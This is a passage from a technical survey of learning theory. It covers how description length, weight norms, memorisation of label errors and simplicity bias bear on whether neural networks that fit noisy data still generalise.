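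The upper bound for arbitrary errors also depends on weight precision. If each weight can take Q values, the bound becomes roughly 1 − Q^(−H(p)). For 8-bit weights, it is 22% when 0.5% of labels are wrong, and a useless 93% when 10% are. The bound is weaker because the network that memorises the errors still uses only the values 0 and 1, but its description uses eight bits for each weight. Tempered overfitting thus follows from these proofs only if the measure describes a random flip pattern in close to the minimum number of bits. Chashkin's bound suggests that ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates also meet this condition.

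### Storing errors without using them

The shortest interpolator is not the most accurate one. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that every interpolator stores the same amount of information about random label errors, exactly H(p) bits per example if the error rate is p everywhere. The amount stored therefore can't explain why some interpolators predict better than others. Nikolaou instead measures how much the prediction at a new input varies from one training set to another, using the entropy of that prediction, which he calls the expressed information.

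In one test, labels depended on a feature with eight values, and 16 other input bits were irrelevant. On average 15% of labels were wrong, and each learner got 4,096 examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training input, had an error rate 12.5 percentage points above the minimum. Nikolaou also built a learner that returns the stored label for any exact input it has seen before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among examples with the same value of the relevant feature. Its error rate was only 0.1 points above the minimum, although both learners fitted nearly every training label. Expressed information was 0.64 bits for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.007 bits for the lookup learner.

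The program that combines parity with the exact 786-bit list resembles the lookup learner because it stores 50 errors and never applies them to another input. A learner that minimises description length rejects this program once the flip pattern is shorter than the list.

### Leaving errors unfitted

A learner can avoid the problem by treating the wrong labels as errors instead of fitting them. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a learner that minimises

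λL(h) + log₂ (m choose k),

where L(h) is the length of hypothesis h and k is the number of training labels it gets wrong. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary two-part code. A larger λ favours simple hypotheses, and as λ approaches zero the learner becomes an interpolator.

In the parity example, plain parity scores 100 + 450 = 550 bits at λ = 1. Parity with a flip pattern scores about 598 bits plus the length of the search program. The ordinary two-part code therefore selects plain parity, but only because of the overhead, since the errors take about 450 bits whether the learner fits them or lists them. At λ = 2 the scores are 650 and at least 1,196, so plain parity scores far lower. At λ = ½ they are 500 and 299 plus half the length of the search program, so the learner fits the errors if the search program is shorter than about 400 bits.

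Zhu and Srebro work out the highest limiting error rate that any code and any distribution can produce for each λ. For λ up to 1 it is

1 − 2^(−H(p)/λ),

where p is now the error rate of some simple hypothesis. At λ = 1 this gives 3.1% for p = 0.5% and 27.8% for p = 10%, the same as the upper bound for the shortest interpolating program. At λ = 2 their more complicated formula gives 1.6% and 16.6%. If λ grows with the number of examples, but more slowly than m/log m, the error rate converges to p. The best choice is around √(m/(L + log₂ m)), or about 9 for 10,000 examples and a 100-bit rule. If λ grows as fast as 10m, the learner ignores the data and may do no better than guessing.

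The worst case at λ = 1 uses many bad hypotheses whose errors are independent. In this example, each bad hypothesis is wrong 27% of the time, while a simple hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time. A bad hypothesis fits m labels by luck with probability 0.73ᵐ, so one of the first (1/0.73)ᵐ or so will fit them all. Encoding its position in the list takes 0.454 bits per label, while encoding the simple hypothesis's errors takes 0.469. Minimising the two-part code length therefore selects the bad hypothesis, however many examples there are.

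This can't happen in the limit if the errors are independent of the inputs. The ordinary two-part code then converges to the true rule for any fixed problem, but no single number of examples is enough for every problem.

The choice of measure matters most for interpolators. With an arbitrary code, an interpolator's limiting error rate can be as close to 100% as one likes, even when a simple hypothesis is nearly always right. Using program size as the measure prevents this. Combining the rule with some flip pattern always gives an interpolator about mH(p) bits longer than the rule, so the shortest interpolating program can't be longer than that. A code without short descriptions for flip patterns doesn't guarantee this limit on length.

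### Networks with short descriptions

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, use a measure between program size and circuit size. They consider networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They write all of a network's weights as a string of symbols, in which a repeated block can be written once, followed by the number of times it repeats. The network's description length is the length of its shortest such string.

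They also define a small programming language with loops, comparisons, addition and simple conditional statements, and show how to turn any program into a network. Each statement becomes a few layers. A loop becomes a block of layers repeated as many times as the loop could run, with a switch that turns the block off when the loop is finished. The network may be enormous, but writing down the number of repetitions takes few symbols. A program with s statements, v variables and no value above B becomes a network whose description length is at most a constant times s³v² log B. By the Occam argument, the shortest-description network that fits m correctly labelled examples has an average error rate of at most a constant times s³v² ln B/m.

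The main example is testing whether a number between 1 and N is prime. The program tries every product of two smaller numbers, and has s = 11 statements, v = 9 variables and values up to N². For large N, the error rate of the shortest-description network is at most of order (ln N)/m. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of 1/ln N. The bound guarantees a lower error rate than that only if m is well above (ln N)². When N is a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, but the bound also contains large constants. The factor s³v² is 107,811, and the full bound is 4.5 million/m times a further unspecified constant.

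The program has three nested loops, and each becomes a block repeated more than N² times. For numbers up to 1,000, the network would have over 10¹⁸ layers. Nobody could build it, but its only role in the theorem is to show that a short description exists. The network with the shortest description could be quite different. Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find it except brute-force search, and the theorem doesn't cover networks trained in the usual way, by gradually adjusting the weights.

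For wrong labels, they add layers that check for each mislabelled input and correct the output to match. This is an exact list, so each wrong label adds a number of symbols proportional to log N. When a fraction p of the labels is wrong, in any pattern, the error rate on correct labels for the prime example is at most

p(1 + 8c ln N)

plus a term that shrinks as m grows, where c is an unspecified constant. Chatterjee and Sudijono describe this as proportional to p, and therefore better for small p than Harel and colleagues' bound for arbitrary errors, which behaves like p ln(1/p). But the factor multiplying p contains ln N. If there is at least one wrong label among fewer than N examples, ln(1/p) is smaller than ln N, so the advantage disappears unless c is very small. If c were 1 and N a billion, 0.5% wrong labels would give a bound of 83%. The difference comes from the code for exceptions,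 since the list identifies each wrong label among all N inputs and a flip pattern separates it only from the other training examples.

### When memorising is necessary

Fitting wrong labels never helps a learner, but an unusual label may be correct. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a learner may have to memorise the labels of kinds it has seen only once to get close to the best possible accuracy.

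Suppose half of all examples follow a simple rule and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 rare types, each with a single label set by a coin flip. In 10,000 training examples, about 1,840 of these types appear exactly once, and they make up 18.4% of future examples. A learner that stores their labels gets all of those right. A learner that discards them as possible noise has to guess, so its error rate is 9.2 percentage points higher. In Feldman's theorem, the extra error is at least the number of once-seen examples that the learner fails to fit, multiplied by the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once. A single unusual example could equally be a rare type or a mistake, so a learner that fits all the rare types will also fit some mistakes.

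Gavin Brown and colleagues, including Feldman, proved a stronger result in 2021 about the inputs themselves. In one of their tasks, each type of example is a long string of bits in which certain positions have fixed values and the rest are random, and the learner has to identify the type of a new string. A learner that has seen only one example of a type can't know which positions are fixed, so it has to keep nearly the whole string. They proved that any sufficiently accurate learner must store almost all the information in a large share of its training examples, even though most of that information turns out to be irrelevant. For 10,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, the learner must store on the order of 10 million bits.

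These results are consistent with the Occam bound, which guarantees that short hypotheses generalise but doesn't imply that long ones fail. In the example with 5,000 rare types, about 3,160 appear in the training set, so an interpolator needs roughly 3,160 bits for their labels. If the rule and the means of recognising types take few bits, the bound 1 − 2^(−L/m) allows an error rate of about 20%. The actual error rate is 9.2%, all of it from types that never appeared in training. In Brown and colleagues' task, L is hundreds of times larger than m, so the bound allows an error rate of practically 100%, even though the learner is accurate.

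## Theorems that tie network weights to programs and circuits

Practical training adjusts a network's weights and rarely searches for a short program or a small circuit. It usually includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Several recent theorems connect weight norms to description length, but which measure of description length the norms correspond to depends on how the network is built.

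### Looped transformers and program size

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, holds one vector for each position in a text. It updates these vectors with a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. A standard transformer has a fixed stack of blocks, each with its own weights. A looped transformer applies a single block repeatedly until one of its neurons signals a halt.

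Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers with constant precision, where every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies between −M and M. The text gains one blank position per step, so the network never runs out of memory. For any function f that some program computes on all strings,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The left side is the smallest sum of the pth powers of the weights, in units of δᵖ, over networks of any width that compute f. With p = 2, it is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. No non-zero weight is smaller than δ, and the best networks use mostly weights of exactly that size, so the left side is in effect the number of non-zero weights. The theorem requires limited precision because a single real number can hold infinitely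 many bits.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. For the first direction, suppose a network has N non-zero weights. At most N of its neurons receive any input, and a program can leave out the rest, so each weight matrix has at most N rows and N columns. The program records the number of non-zero entries in each row, using bits proportional to N, and then the column of each entry, using log₂ N bits. The values take a few bits each, and a simulator of fixed length runs the network. K(f) is therefore at most about N log₂ N, so N is at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

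In the other direction, the network has to store an n-bit program in fewer than n non-zero weights. Musat encodes the program in the positions of those weights. In a b × b matrix with k entries equal to δ and the rest zero, the zeros add nothing to the norm, but the choice of which entries are non-zero can encode at least k log₂(b²/k) bits. If b is about n/(log₂ n)², a k close to n/log₂ n is enough to store the whole program.

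The network then reads its own weights using a row pointer and a column pointer, each a set of b neurons with exactly one on. Each pass through the loop reads one entry and advances the column pointer, and the row pointer advances at the end of each row. This machinery takes about 11b weights, which is negligible compared with k when n is large. The network writes the stored string into its text, and a fixed set of additional weights simulates a universal Turing machine that decodes and runs the program.

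The theorem's two sides approach each other slowly. With this choice of b, the matrix has enough entries to hold the program only when n exceeds 65,536 bits. For a program of 2³⁰ (about a billion) bits, the matrix has about 104 million non-zero weights, nearly three times the 36 million that n/log₂ n gives.

### What an exception costs in weights

When K(f) grows by one bit, K(f)/log₂ K(f) grows by about 1/log₂ K(f). An exception that takes 15.7 bits to describe would therefore add about half a weight to a network whose function takes a billion bits. The same exception would add less to a larger network, because a larger matrix has more possible positions for a weight, so each position carries more information.

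This figure is an average and doesn't apply to a handful of exceptions. The theorem fixes only a ratio, and an error that is a tiny fraction of a billion bits could easily be larger than the contribution of 50 exceptions. The figure is more informative for long lists. If 10% of all 20-bit inputs are exceptions, the list takes 492,000 bits, and the formula gives about 26,000 weights. Nearly every such list needs a circuit of at least 30,000 gates. The two numbers are close because a weight's position and the source of a gate's input both carry a logarithmic number of bits.

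Looped networks and circuits differ much more in the size they need to implement a rule. The earlier hash function takes 3,000 bits as a program or 100,000 gates as a circuit, and the formula gives about 260 weights for a looped network. The theorem doesn't guarantee the formula for numbers this small, but they illustrate the pattern. K/log₂ K rises with K, so minimizing a looped network's norm selects between a rule and a list much as minimizing program length does.

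Musat also uses the norm to derive an Occam bound on test error. The description length in the bound is N log₂ N plus a multiple of N, regardless of the network's width. A related result on weight decay shows that the network that minimises loss plus penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on program size, if the training loss is measured in bits and the decay coefficient is close to log₂ of the best achievable two-part code length. Misjudging that length by a factor of two changes the logarithm by only one, so the coefficient needs little tuning.

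These results all concern the global minimum. The proofs don't imply that training reaches it, and the networks they construct look nothing like trained ones.

### Residual networks and circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) connects a different norm with circuit size for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to a running state. These networks can have any depth and width, but each layer has its own weights, so the network has no loops.

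The functions take real values, which a circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates f with root-mean-square error at most ε, and suppose this number grows like ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages random samples, needs about ε⁻² samples to reach error ε, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. A function with γ above 2 is "harder than Monte Carlo", because halving the error takes more than four times as many gates.

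To compare functions at the same rate γ, let ‖f‖ be the smallest number for which C(f, ε) ≤ (‖f‖/ε)^γ at every ε. Jacot proves that when γ > 2,

‖f₁ + … + fₘ‖ ≤ c(‖f₁‖ + … + ‖fₘ‖),

where c depends on γ but not on m. Up to this constant, the functions that circuits can approximate with a given budget form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of them is also in the set.

This means, surprisingly, that an accurate average of 1,000 functions does not need 1,000 accurate circuits. The proof uses a construction that computes many randomly chosen functions coarsely, then corrects the result with progressively fewer, more accurate circuits. Because the corrections are small, a few samples are enough to average them well. The argument works when γ > 2, because the most accurate circuits then account for most of the gates and only a few of them are needed. It fails when γ < 2, because the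 many coarse circuits then account for most of the gates.

Convexity could make small circuits easier to find. In a convex problem, a learner can move from a poor solution to the best one through mixtures that keep improving. Ordinary circuit search has no such path, since changing one gate can ruin the function. But the convexity here holds for the set of functions, while training moves through the space of weights, where the norm isn't convex. Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent finds near-minimal circuits to future work. The convex version of the problem also has exponentially many basic functions to combine, so solving it could still take too long in the worst case.

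The norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by a bound on how strongly it can affect the output. If this sum is R, one can delete weights at random, with the influential ones less likely to be deleted, and rescale the rest to compensate. Keeping about R²/ε² connections gives an error of ε, and a circuit can compute the remaining network with about that many gates, apart from logarithmic factors. To translate a circuit into a network, one replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. R is then roughly proportional to the number of gates if the circuit has few layers.

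Translating a circuit into a network and back can therefore square its size. Minimising R guarantees only that the learner finds a circuit no larger than about the square of the minimum size. For parity on 20 bits, that limit would be 5,776 gates instead of 76, before counting constants. Jacot suggests that the gap may be smaller when intermediate steps of the computation vary smoothly. The norm also penalises functions that change abruptly, even if a small circuit computes them.

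The theorem barely constrains how much a rare exception adds to the norm, because its lower and upper bounds measure error differently. The lower bound uses average error. Flipping 50 of the 1,048,576 answers to parity creates a root-mean-square error of only 0.7%, so at any coarser tolerance the circuit for plain parity is good enough. The extra gates matter only when ε is below 0.007, and there they have little effect on ‖f‖, which depends on the largest value of ε^γ C(f, ε). The upper bound uses the worst error on any input, so a single exception counts in full. For a residual network, 50 exceptions might therefore add anything from almost nothing to the full contribution of their gates.

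### Two-layer networks and normal forms

An exact result is possible for a much simpler architecture. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-to-one correspondence between certain two-layer networks and formulas in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is an OR of clauses, and each clause is an AND of input bits or their negations. For example, parity on two bits is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). Its length is four because input bits appear in it four times.

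Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives a construction in which each hidden unit represents a clause, with a weight of 1 for a plain bit, −1 for a negated bit and 0 for a bit the clause leaves out. The unit's bias is 1 minus the number of plain bits, so its output is 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The output layer takes the OR of the hidden units and can negate the result. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) had used one hidden unit per clause to show that 2ⁿ⁻¹ units are enough for any function of n bits.

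Each non-zero weight in the first layer corresponds to one mention of an input bit in the normal form. The smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights therefore exactly equals the length of the shortest normal form.

A normal form is a circuit with one layer of ANDs and a single OR, and parity needs a very large one. Each AND clause must include every bit, because changing any bit changes the parity. Parity on n bits therefore needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses of n bits each. For 20 bits that is 10,485,760 non-zero weights, compared with 76 gates in an unrestricted circuit. No other function of 20 bits needs a longer normal form.

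Exceptions to parity therefore make the network smaller. If parity gives 1 and the exceptional answer is 0, one clause of 20 mentions disappears. If parity gives 0 and the exceptional answer is 1, the 20 inputs that differ from the exception in one bit all have the answer 1, and each one's clause can now leave out that bit. The shortened clauses also cover the exceptional input, so it needs no clause of its own, and the total again falls by 20. Fifty exceptions, provided they are not close together, reduce the norm by 1,000. If the rule were a constant function instead of parity, the same 50 exceptions would add 1,000.

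In Mingard's Bayesian analysis, weight decay of strength λ multiplies the probability of a function by about e^(−λk), where k is the length of the function's shortest normal form. In this architecture, weight decay therefore favors functions with short normal forms, and it can penalize a rule that has a one-line program if the rule's shortest normal form is long.

### Choosing the description length

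Training can use a measure other than the norm. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a description length for transformer weights that matches program size up to a constant. Their two-part code uses a prior to describe the weights. They call a family of such codes asymptotically optimal if its minimum total length is at most a constant above that of the best program-based code with the same limits on time and memory. These limits can grow without bound.

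The proof that such codes exist uses a transformer that emulates a universal Turing machine and reads a program from extra vectors placed before the input. The prior assigns probability 2⁻ˡ to weights that encode an l-bit program and zero to weights that encode no program. This prior satisfies the definition but is useless for training, because almost every setting of the weights has an infinite description length.

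Their practical version gives each weight a probability distribution, built from several bell curves, instead of a single value. The number of bits counted for a weight depends on how far its distribution differs from a prior that many weights share. A weight that the network doesn't use can keep the prior distribution, so the unused part of the program space adds no bits. Shaw and colleagues prove that this code is also asymptotically optimal. It is differentiable too, so standard optimisers can work on it.

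They tested it on parity by training transformers on bit strings and measuring their accuracy on a length-generalisation test. For comparison, they built one solution by hand with a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
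| Random | Fit the labels | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training set perfectly. The objective strongly favours the hand-built solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, but the optimiser didn't find anything close to it from random weights. Shaw and colleagues found one possible explanation in a smaller network trained to copy its input. The shared prior in that network had collapsed to a single peak, while the good solution used several narrow peaks around which the weights could cluster.

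The experiment covers only one task, but it shows that a description length can rank the right solution first by an enormous margin and still give the optimiser no usable path to it. A norm theorem does not separate the question of how solutions rank from the question of whether an optimiser can reach them.

### Volume instead of norm

The norm theorems concern the single best setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner uses every setting that fits the data, so the relevant measure is how much of the weight space computes a given function.

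*From SLT to AIT* extends its regret bound to such a learner. The learner starts with a uniform distribution over a bounded region of weight space. For a particular setting w, let V be the fraction of the region whose networks give log-probabilities within ε of w's on every possible input. Over n labels,

expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w + nε + log₂(1/V).

The proof again uses dominance, since the settings counted in V are part of the learner's mixture and have total weight V. The last term acts as the description length of w at precision ε. If one setting in 2⁹⁰⁰ computes f closely enough, the learner's total loss exceeds that of a network that computes f from the start by at most 900 bits plus the tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because a single exact setting of real-valued weights has zero volume. As in the program version, the inputs can be arbitrary.

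The bound doesn't determine how large V is for a function with a short program. *From SLT to AIT* frames this question as two conjectures about exchanging networks for universal machines with limited time and memory. The first is that such a machine, given enough of both, predicts as well as the network, apart from the bits needed to describe the network's architecture. This is plausible because a program can simulate a network. The second is the converse, that the network predicts as well as the machine, apart from the overhead of building the machine out of weights.

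The converse is probably false in general. A family of polynomials counts as a network under the post's definition, but it can't simulate a universal machine. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate one, but an attempted proof for them failed because their unused weights, unlike a program's unused bits, can't all be set freely. A strongly negative bias keeps an unused neuron inactive, so its other weights can vary widely, but the bias itself can't. The attempt therefore gave a description length in the network that was a multiple of the program's length. If that multiple were two, a program with a prior probability of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ on the machine would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ in the network.

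Unused parts can have a large effect in the two-layer networks. Suppose there are 20 inputs and 2¹⁹ hidden units, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function that copies the first input bit has a normal form of length one, but a random network computes it only if all 524,288 clauses treat that bit in the same way. The probability of this is about 2⁻⁸³¹⁰⁰⁰. A function that is constant except at one input has a normal form of length 20. A random network computes it if no clause holds at that input, which has a probability of about 2⁻²²⁸.

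Copying a bit is thus the simpler function by the norm, but random weights are far more likely to produce the constant with an exception. The exception still takes 228 bits of prior probability, compared with 20 bits in a program, because almost every hidden unit contributes a clause, whether or not the function needs it. Harel and colleagues avoided this in their theorem about random networks by giving each neuron a scaling factor that can switch it off.

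Musat considers ever larger looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. The universal prior avoids both problems because it gives every short program a fixed positive weight. It remains open whether networks with many non-zero weights still produce a reasonable distribution over functions, or whether drawing the network's size at random would help.

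The minimum norm also cannot serve directly as an exponent in a prior. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of program size K, and a weight of the form β^(−K/log₂ K) shrinks too slowly to offset that growth, so the weights sum to infinity for every β.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, also measures volume but averages the error over the training distribution. Let V(ε) now be the volume of weight settings whose average loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

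V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a different quantity from the decay strength above. If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², then w can range over an interval proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval is proportional to the fourth root of ε, and λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect adds nothing.

λ is half the number of parameters in ordinary statistical models, but it can be much lower in neural networks because the loss is flat in many directions. With n examples, a Bayesian learner can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, so specifying a solution takes about λ log₂ n bits. For example, specifying a network with λ = 1,000 takes about 20,000 bits when n is a million.

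Because of the averaging, the 50 exceptions add little to the volume term while n is well below 21,000. Parity and f differ on about one input in 21,000, so a tolerance of 1/n lets many networks that compute plain parity count as matching f. To cover inputs from outside the training distribution, the bound in *From SLT to AIT* requires agreement on every possible input, so it includes the exceptions even when n is small.

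A low learning coefficient doesn't imply a short description. One example is a universal machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program, where the model's parameters are the probabilities of misreading. A program symbol that affects the output normally adds 1/2 to the coefficient. If no single misreading of that symbol changes the output, the loss rises more slowly as errors become more likely, and the symbol adds at most 1/3. A program can achieve this by repeating its computation and taking a majority vote. Two programs of the same length can therefore have different coefficients, and learning favours the one that corrects errors, although it takes longer to run. Program size is the same for both, and a penalty on running time would favour the faster one.

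Researchers have also disputed whether the coefficient explains generalisation at all, using x² and x⁴ as the example. Suppose a model with one weight, w, computes x² + w near w = 0 and x⁴ + (w − 10)² near w = 10. If the training inputs are all −1, 0 or 1, x² and x⁴ fit equally well. The squared error is w² near the first solution and (w − 10)⁴ near the second, so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. After a million examples, the learner favours x⁴ by about 32 to 1, although x² is at least as simple to describe.

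Critics conclude that the coefficient describes how weights represent functions, not the functions themselves. The theory's assumptions allow models that generalise badly, so it can't explain on its own why real networks generalise well. Defenders answer that a theory of deep learning should predict what networks learn, so the coefficient is the better measure if networks tend to learn solutions with low coefficients rather than those with short programs.

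The critics are right about the narrower point, since swapping the two formulas for the error would reverse the preference. The coefficient could still be a good predictor for real architectures, but any link from low coefficients to short programs has to come from the architecture. The unproved conjecture that networks can match a universal machine is an attempt to state such a link.

### What looping changes

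Whether a network's size tracks program size or circuit size depends largely on whether it reuses the same weights each time it repeats a step. For parity on n bits, the norm of a two-layer network grows like n2ⁿ⁻¹. An unlooped deep network can implement the circuit of 4(n − 1) gates with separate weights for each step, while a looped transformer uses the same weights for every input length.

Shaw and colleagues show how the description length depends on which of their codes is used. Suppose a transformer emulates a program of l bits and has room for s symbols of memory and t steps. If the layers share their weights, the weights take only a few distinct values and the program space is no longer than necessary, the description takes about l + log₂ s bits. If the layers share weights but the code uses the same number of bits for every weight, the description grows in proportion to s. If the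 layers don't share weights either, a further term grows in proportion to t, because the layers for each step must be described separately.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's code removes that penalty without changing the network, because it writes a repeated block only once. A weight norm can't avoid the penalty, because it adds up the weights in every copy.

The bounds also depend on how zero weights are counted. Shaw and colleagues find that their bound grows with the square of the program's length if the program is stored in the MLP weights instead of in extra input vectors, because the matrices become both wider and taller and the code uses bits for every entry, including zeros. Musat also stores the program in MLP weights, but uses a norm that ignores zeros and so counts less than one weight per bit of the program.

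Looping and unlimited memory are separate requirements. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* considers networks that can feed their outputs back into themselves and run for any number of steps. Their sizes are polynomially related to the sizes of rule systems in which bits repeatedly update one another. Such a system can reuse its rules as a program does, but its memory is limited to its bits. To handle inputs of every length, Musat's network needs a text that grows with each step.

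A standard transformer that answers in a single pass is closer to a circuit, although it reuses its weights across positions. When it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it applies the same weights again for each new token, and with enough steps it can be as general as a Turing machine. This difference could determine whether a minimum-size network learns a slow rule, such as the hash function, or memorises the rule's results.

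## Experiments on small networks

Researchers can use small networks to study which functions random weights produce and which ones training finds. Theorems about the smallest possible weights don't determine either. In some experiments, researchers draw the weights at random many times and count how often each function appears. In others, they train networks on data that either a rule or a memorised list can fit, and check which one the network uses.

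### Sampling random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled the weights of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. For each draw, they ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the truth table. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them. If all tables were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different tables.

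Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the function at rank r, counting from the most common, was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r).

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%, and the thousandth most common about 1 in 89,000. Across all 2¹²⁸ functions, the formula's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are only enough to check it over fewer than ten of those orders. Changing the distribution of the weights barely altered the curve.

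The common functions also had low complexity estimates, as one would expect from a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here K̃ is an estimate of program size, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The reasoning resembles that of the coding theorem. A short program can describe the architecture and the distribution of weights, calculate every function's probability, and give each function a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. A function with high probability must therefore have a short description. The bound doesn't imply that simple functions are common, since a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it.

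The bound is also meant for large systems. With seven inputs, the program that describes the network could easily be longer than the 128-bit truth table, and the theory would then allow any pattern of frequencies. The evidence for a bias towards simplicity in this network is therefore the measured correlation.

### What stands in for program size

Program size can't be computed, so these studies estimate it by compressing the truth table with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method reads the table from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. For a table of n bits, the Lempel–Ziv complexity is log₂ n (7 for a 128-bit table) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A constant table gets the value log₂ n.

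For example, the function that copies the first input bit has a table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The table splits into three words: a single zero, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining 63 ones. Its complexity is 21. A random table has about 20 words and a complexity of about 140, which is more than the 128 bits needed to write the table out. Parity has 13 words and a complexity of 91, which is closer to a random table's than to the copied bit's, although one line of code or 24 gates can compute it.

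Lempel–Ziv complexity is too coarse to count the bits needed to specify an exception. Specifying one changed entry in a constant table takes seven bits, but the change usually raises the complexity from 7 to 24.5. As with other compressors, the value can also be as high for a rule whose outputs look random as for a truly random table. It also depends on the order in which the table lists the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues use numerical order and expect little difference between simple orderings.

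Lempel–Ziv complexity doesn't distinguish program size from circuit size either, because it detects only repetition, which lowers both. A program can copy a repeated stretch, and a circuit can compute it once and reuse the result. When the two sizes differ most, as in the earlier hash example, the table often contains no visible repetition, so its Lempel–Ziv complexity is high even though the program is short. The two sizes also can't differ much with only seven inputs, since a selector circuit like the one described earlier can compute any function of seven bits with about 110 gates.

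Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with other measures, including the balance of zeros and ones, the sensitivity of the output to single-bit changes, and the number of operations in a short normal form. All of them correlated with probability. The balance of zeros and ones doesn't explain the results by itself, because networks trained only on functions with equal numbers of each still made more errors on functions with higher Lempel–Ziv complexity. The networks also did well on some non-random functions with the maximum Lempel–Ziv value, so their bias seems to favour regularities that the compressor doesn't detect.

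### Varying the strength of the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't prove that the bias towards simple functions makes trained networks generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this by changing the strength of the bias without changing the architecture. The experiment uses networks with ten layers of 40 units that apply the tanh function, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Large initial weights put such a network into a chaotic regime, which weakens the bias. The paper varies the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 and estimates the probabilities from 100 million draws.

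They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training label was right, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit would be right on half the test inputs on average. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than those that started with 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

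The explanation depends on the number of functions of complexity K, which grows like 2ᴷ. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly like 2⁻ᴷ. The two cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Even so, there are so many complex functions that a random network almost always computes one of them.

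The same counting shows when a learner will add exceptions that the data don't require. If the target is a simple rule, 7.6 million functions fit the training set but break the rule on exactly five of the 64 unseen inputs. Specifying five of the 128 inputs takes 28 bits, so a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ gives each of these functions 2⁻²⁸ of the rule's weight. Together they have about 3% of its weight. If the prior were proportional to 2^(−0.8K) instead, they would have 1.4 times as much weight as the rule.

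Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network has that complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training set. They compared this prediction with networks trained from 1,000 different starting points. Ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit every label, so they used a variant that returns more often to examples the network gets wrong. For several targets and training-set sizes, the prediction matched the main features of the distribution of complexities among the trained networks. In these small networks, the architecture and the initial weights therefore account for most of what training produces.

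Another test excluded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising the limit made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network, because that network rarely learned a complex function even when the limit allowed one.

They also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with none, a quarter or half of the labels corrupted. All the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The networks with the stronger bias had lower test error, but their advantage shrank with more wrong labels. This test involves memorised exceptions, but it measures their combined effect on accuracy, not what each adds to the description.

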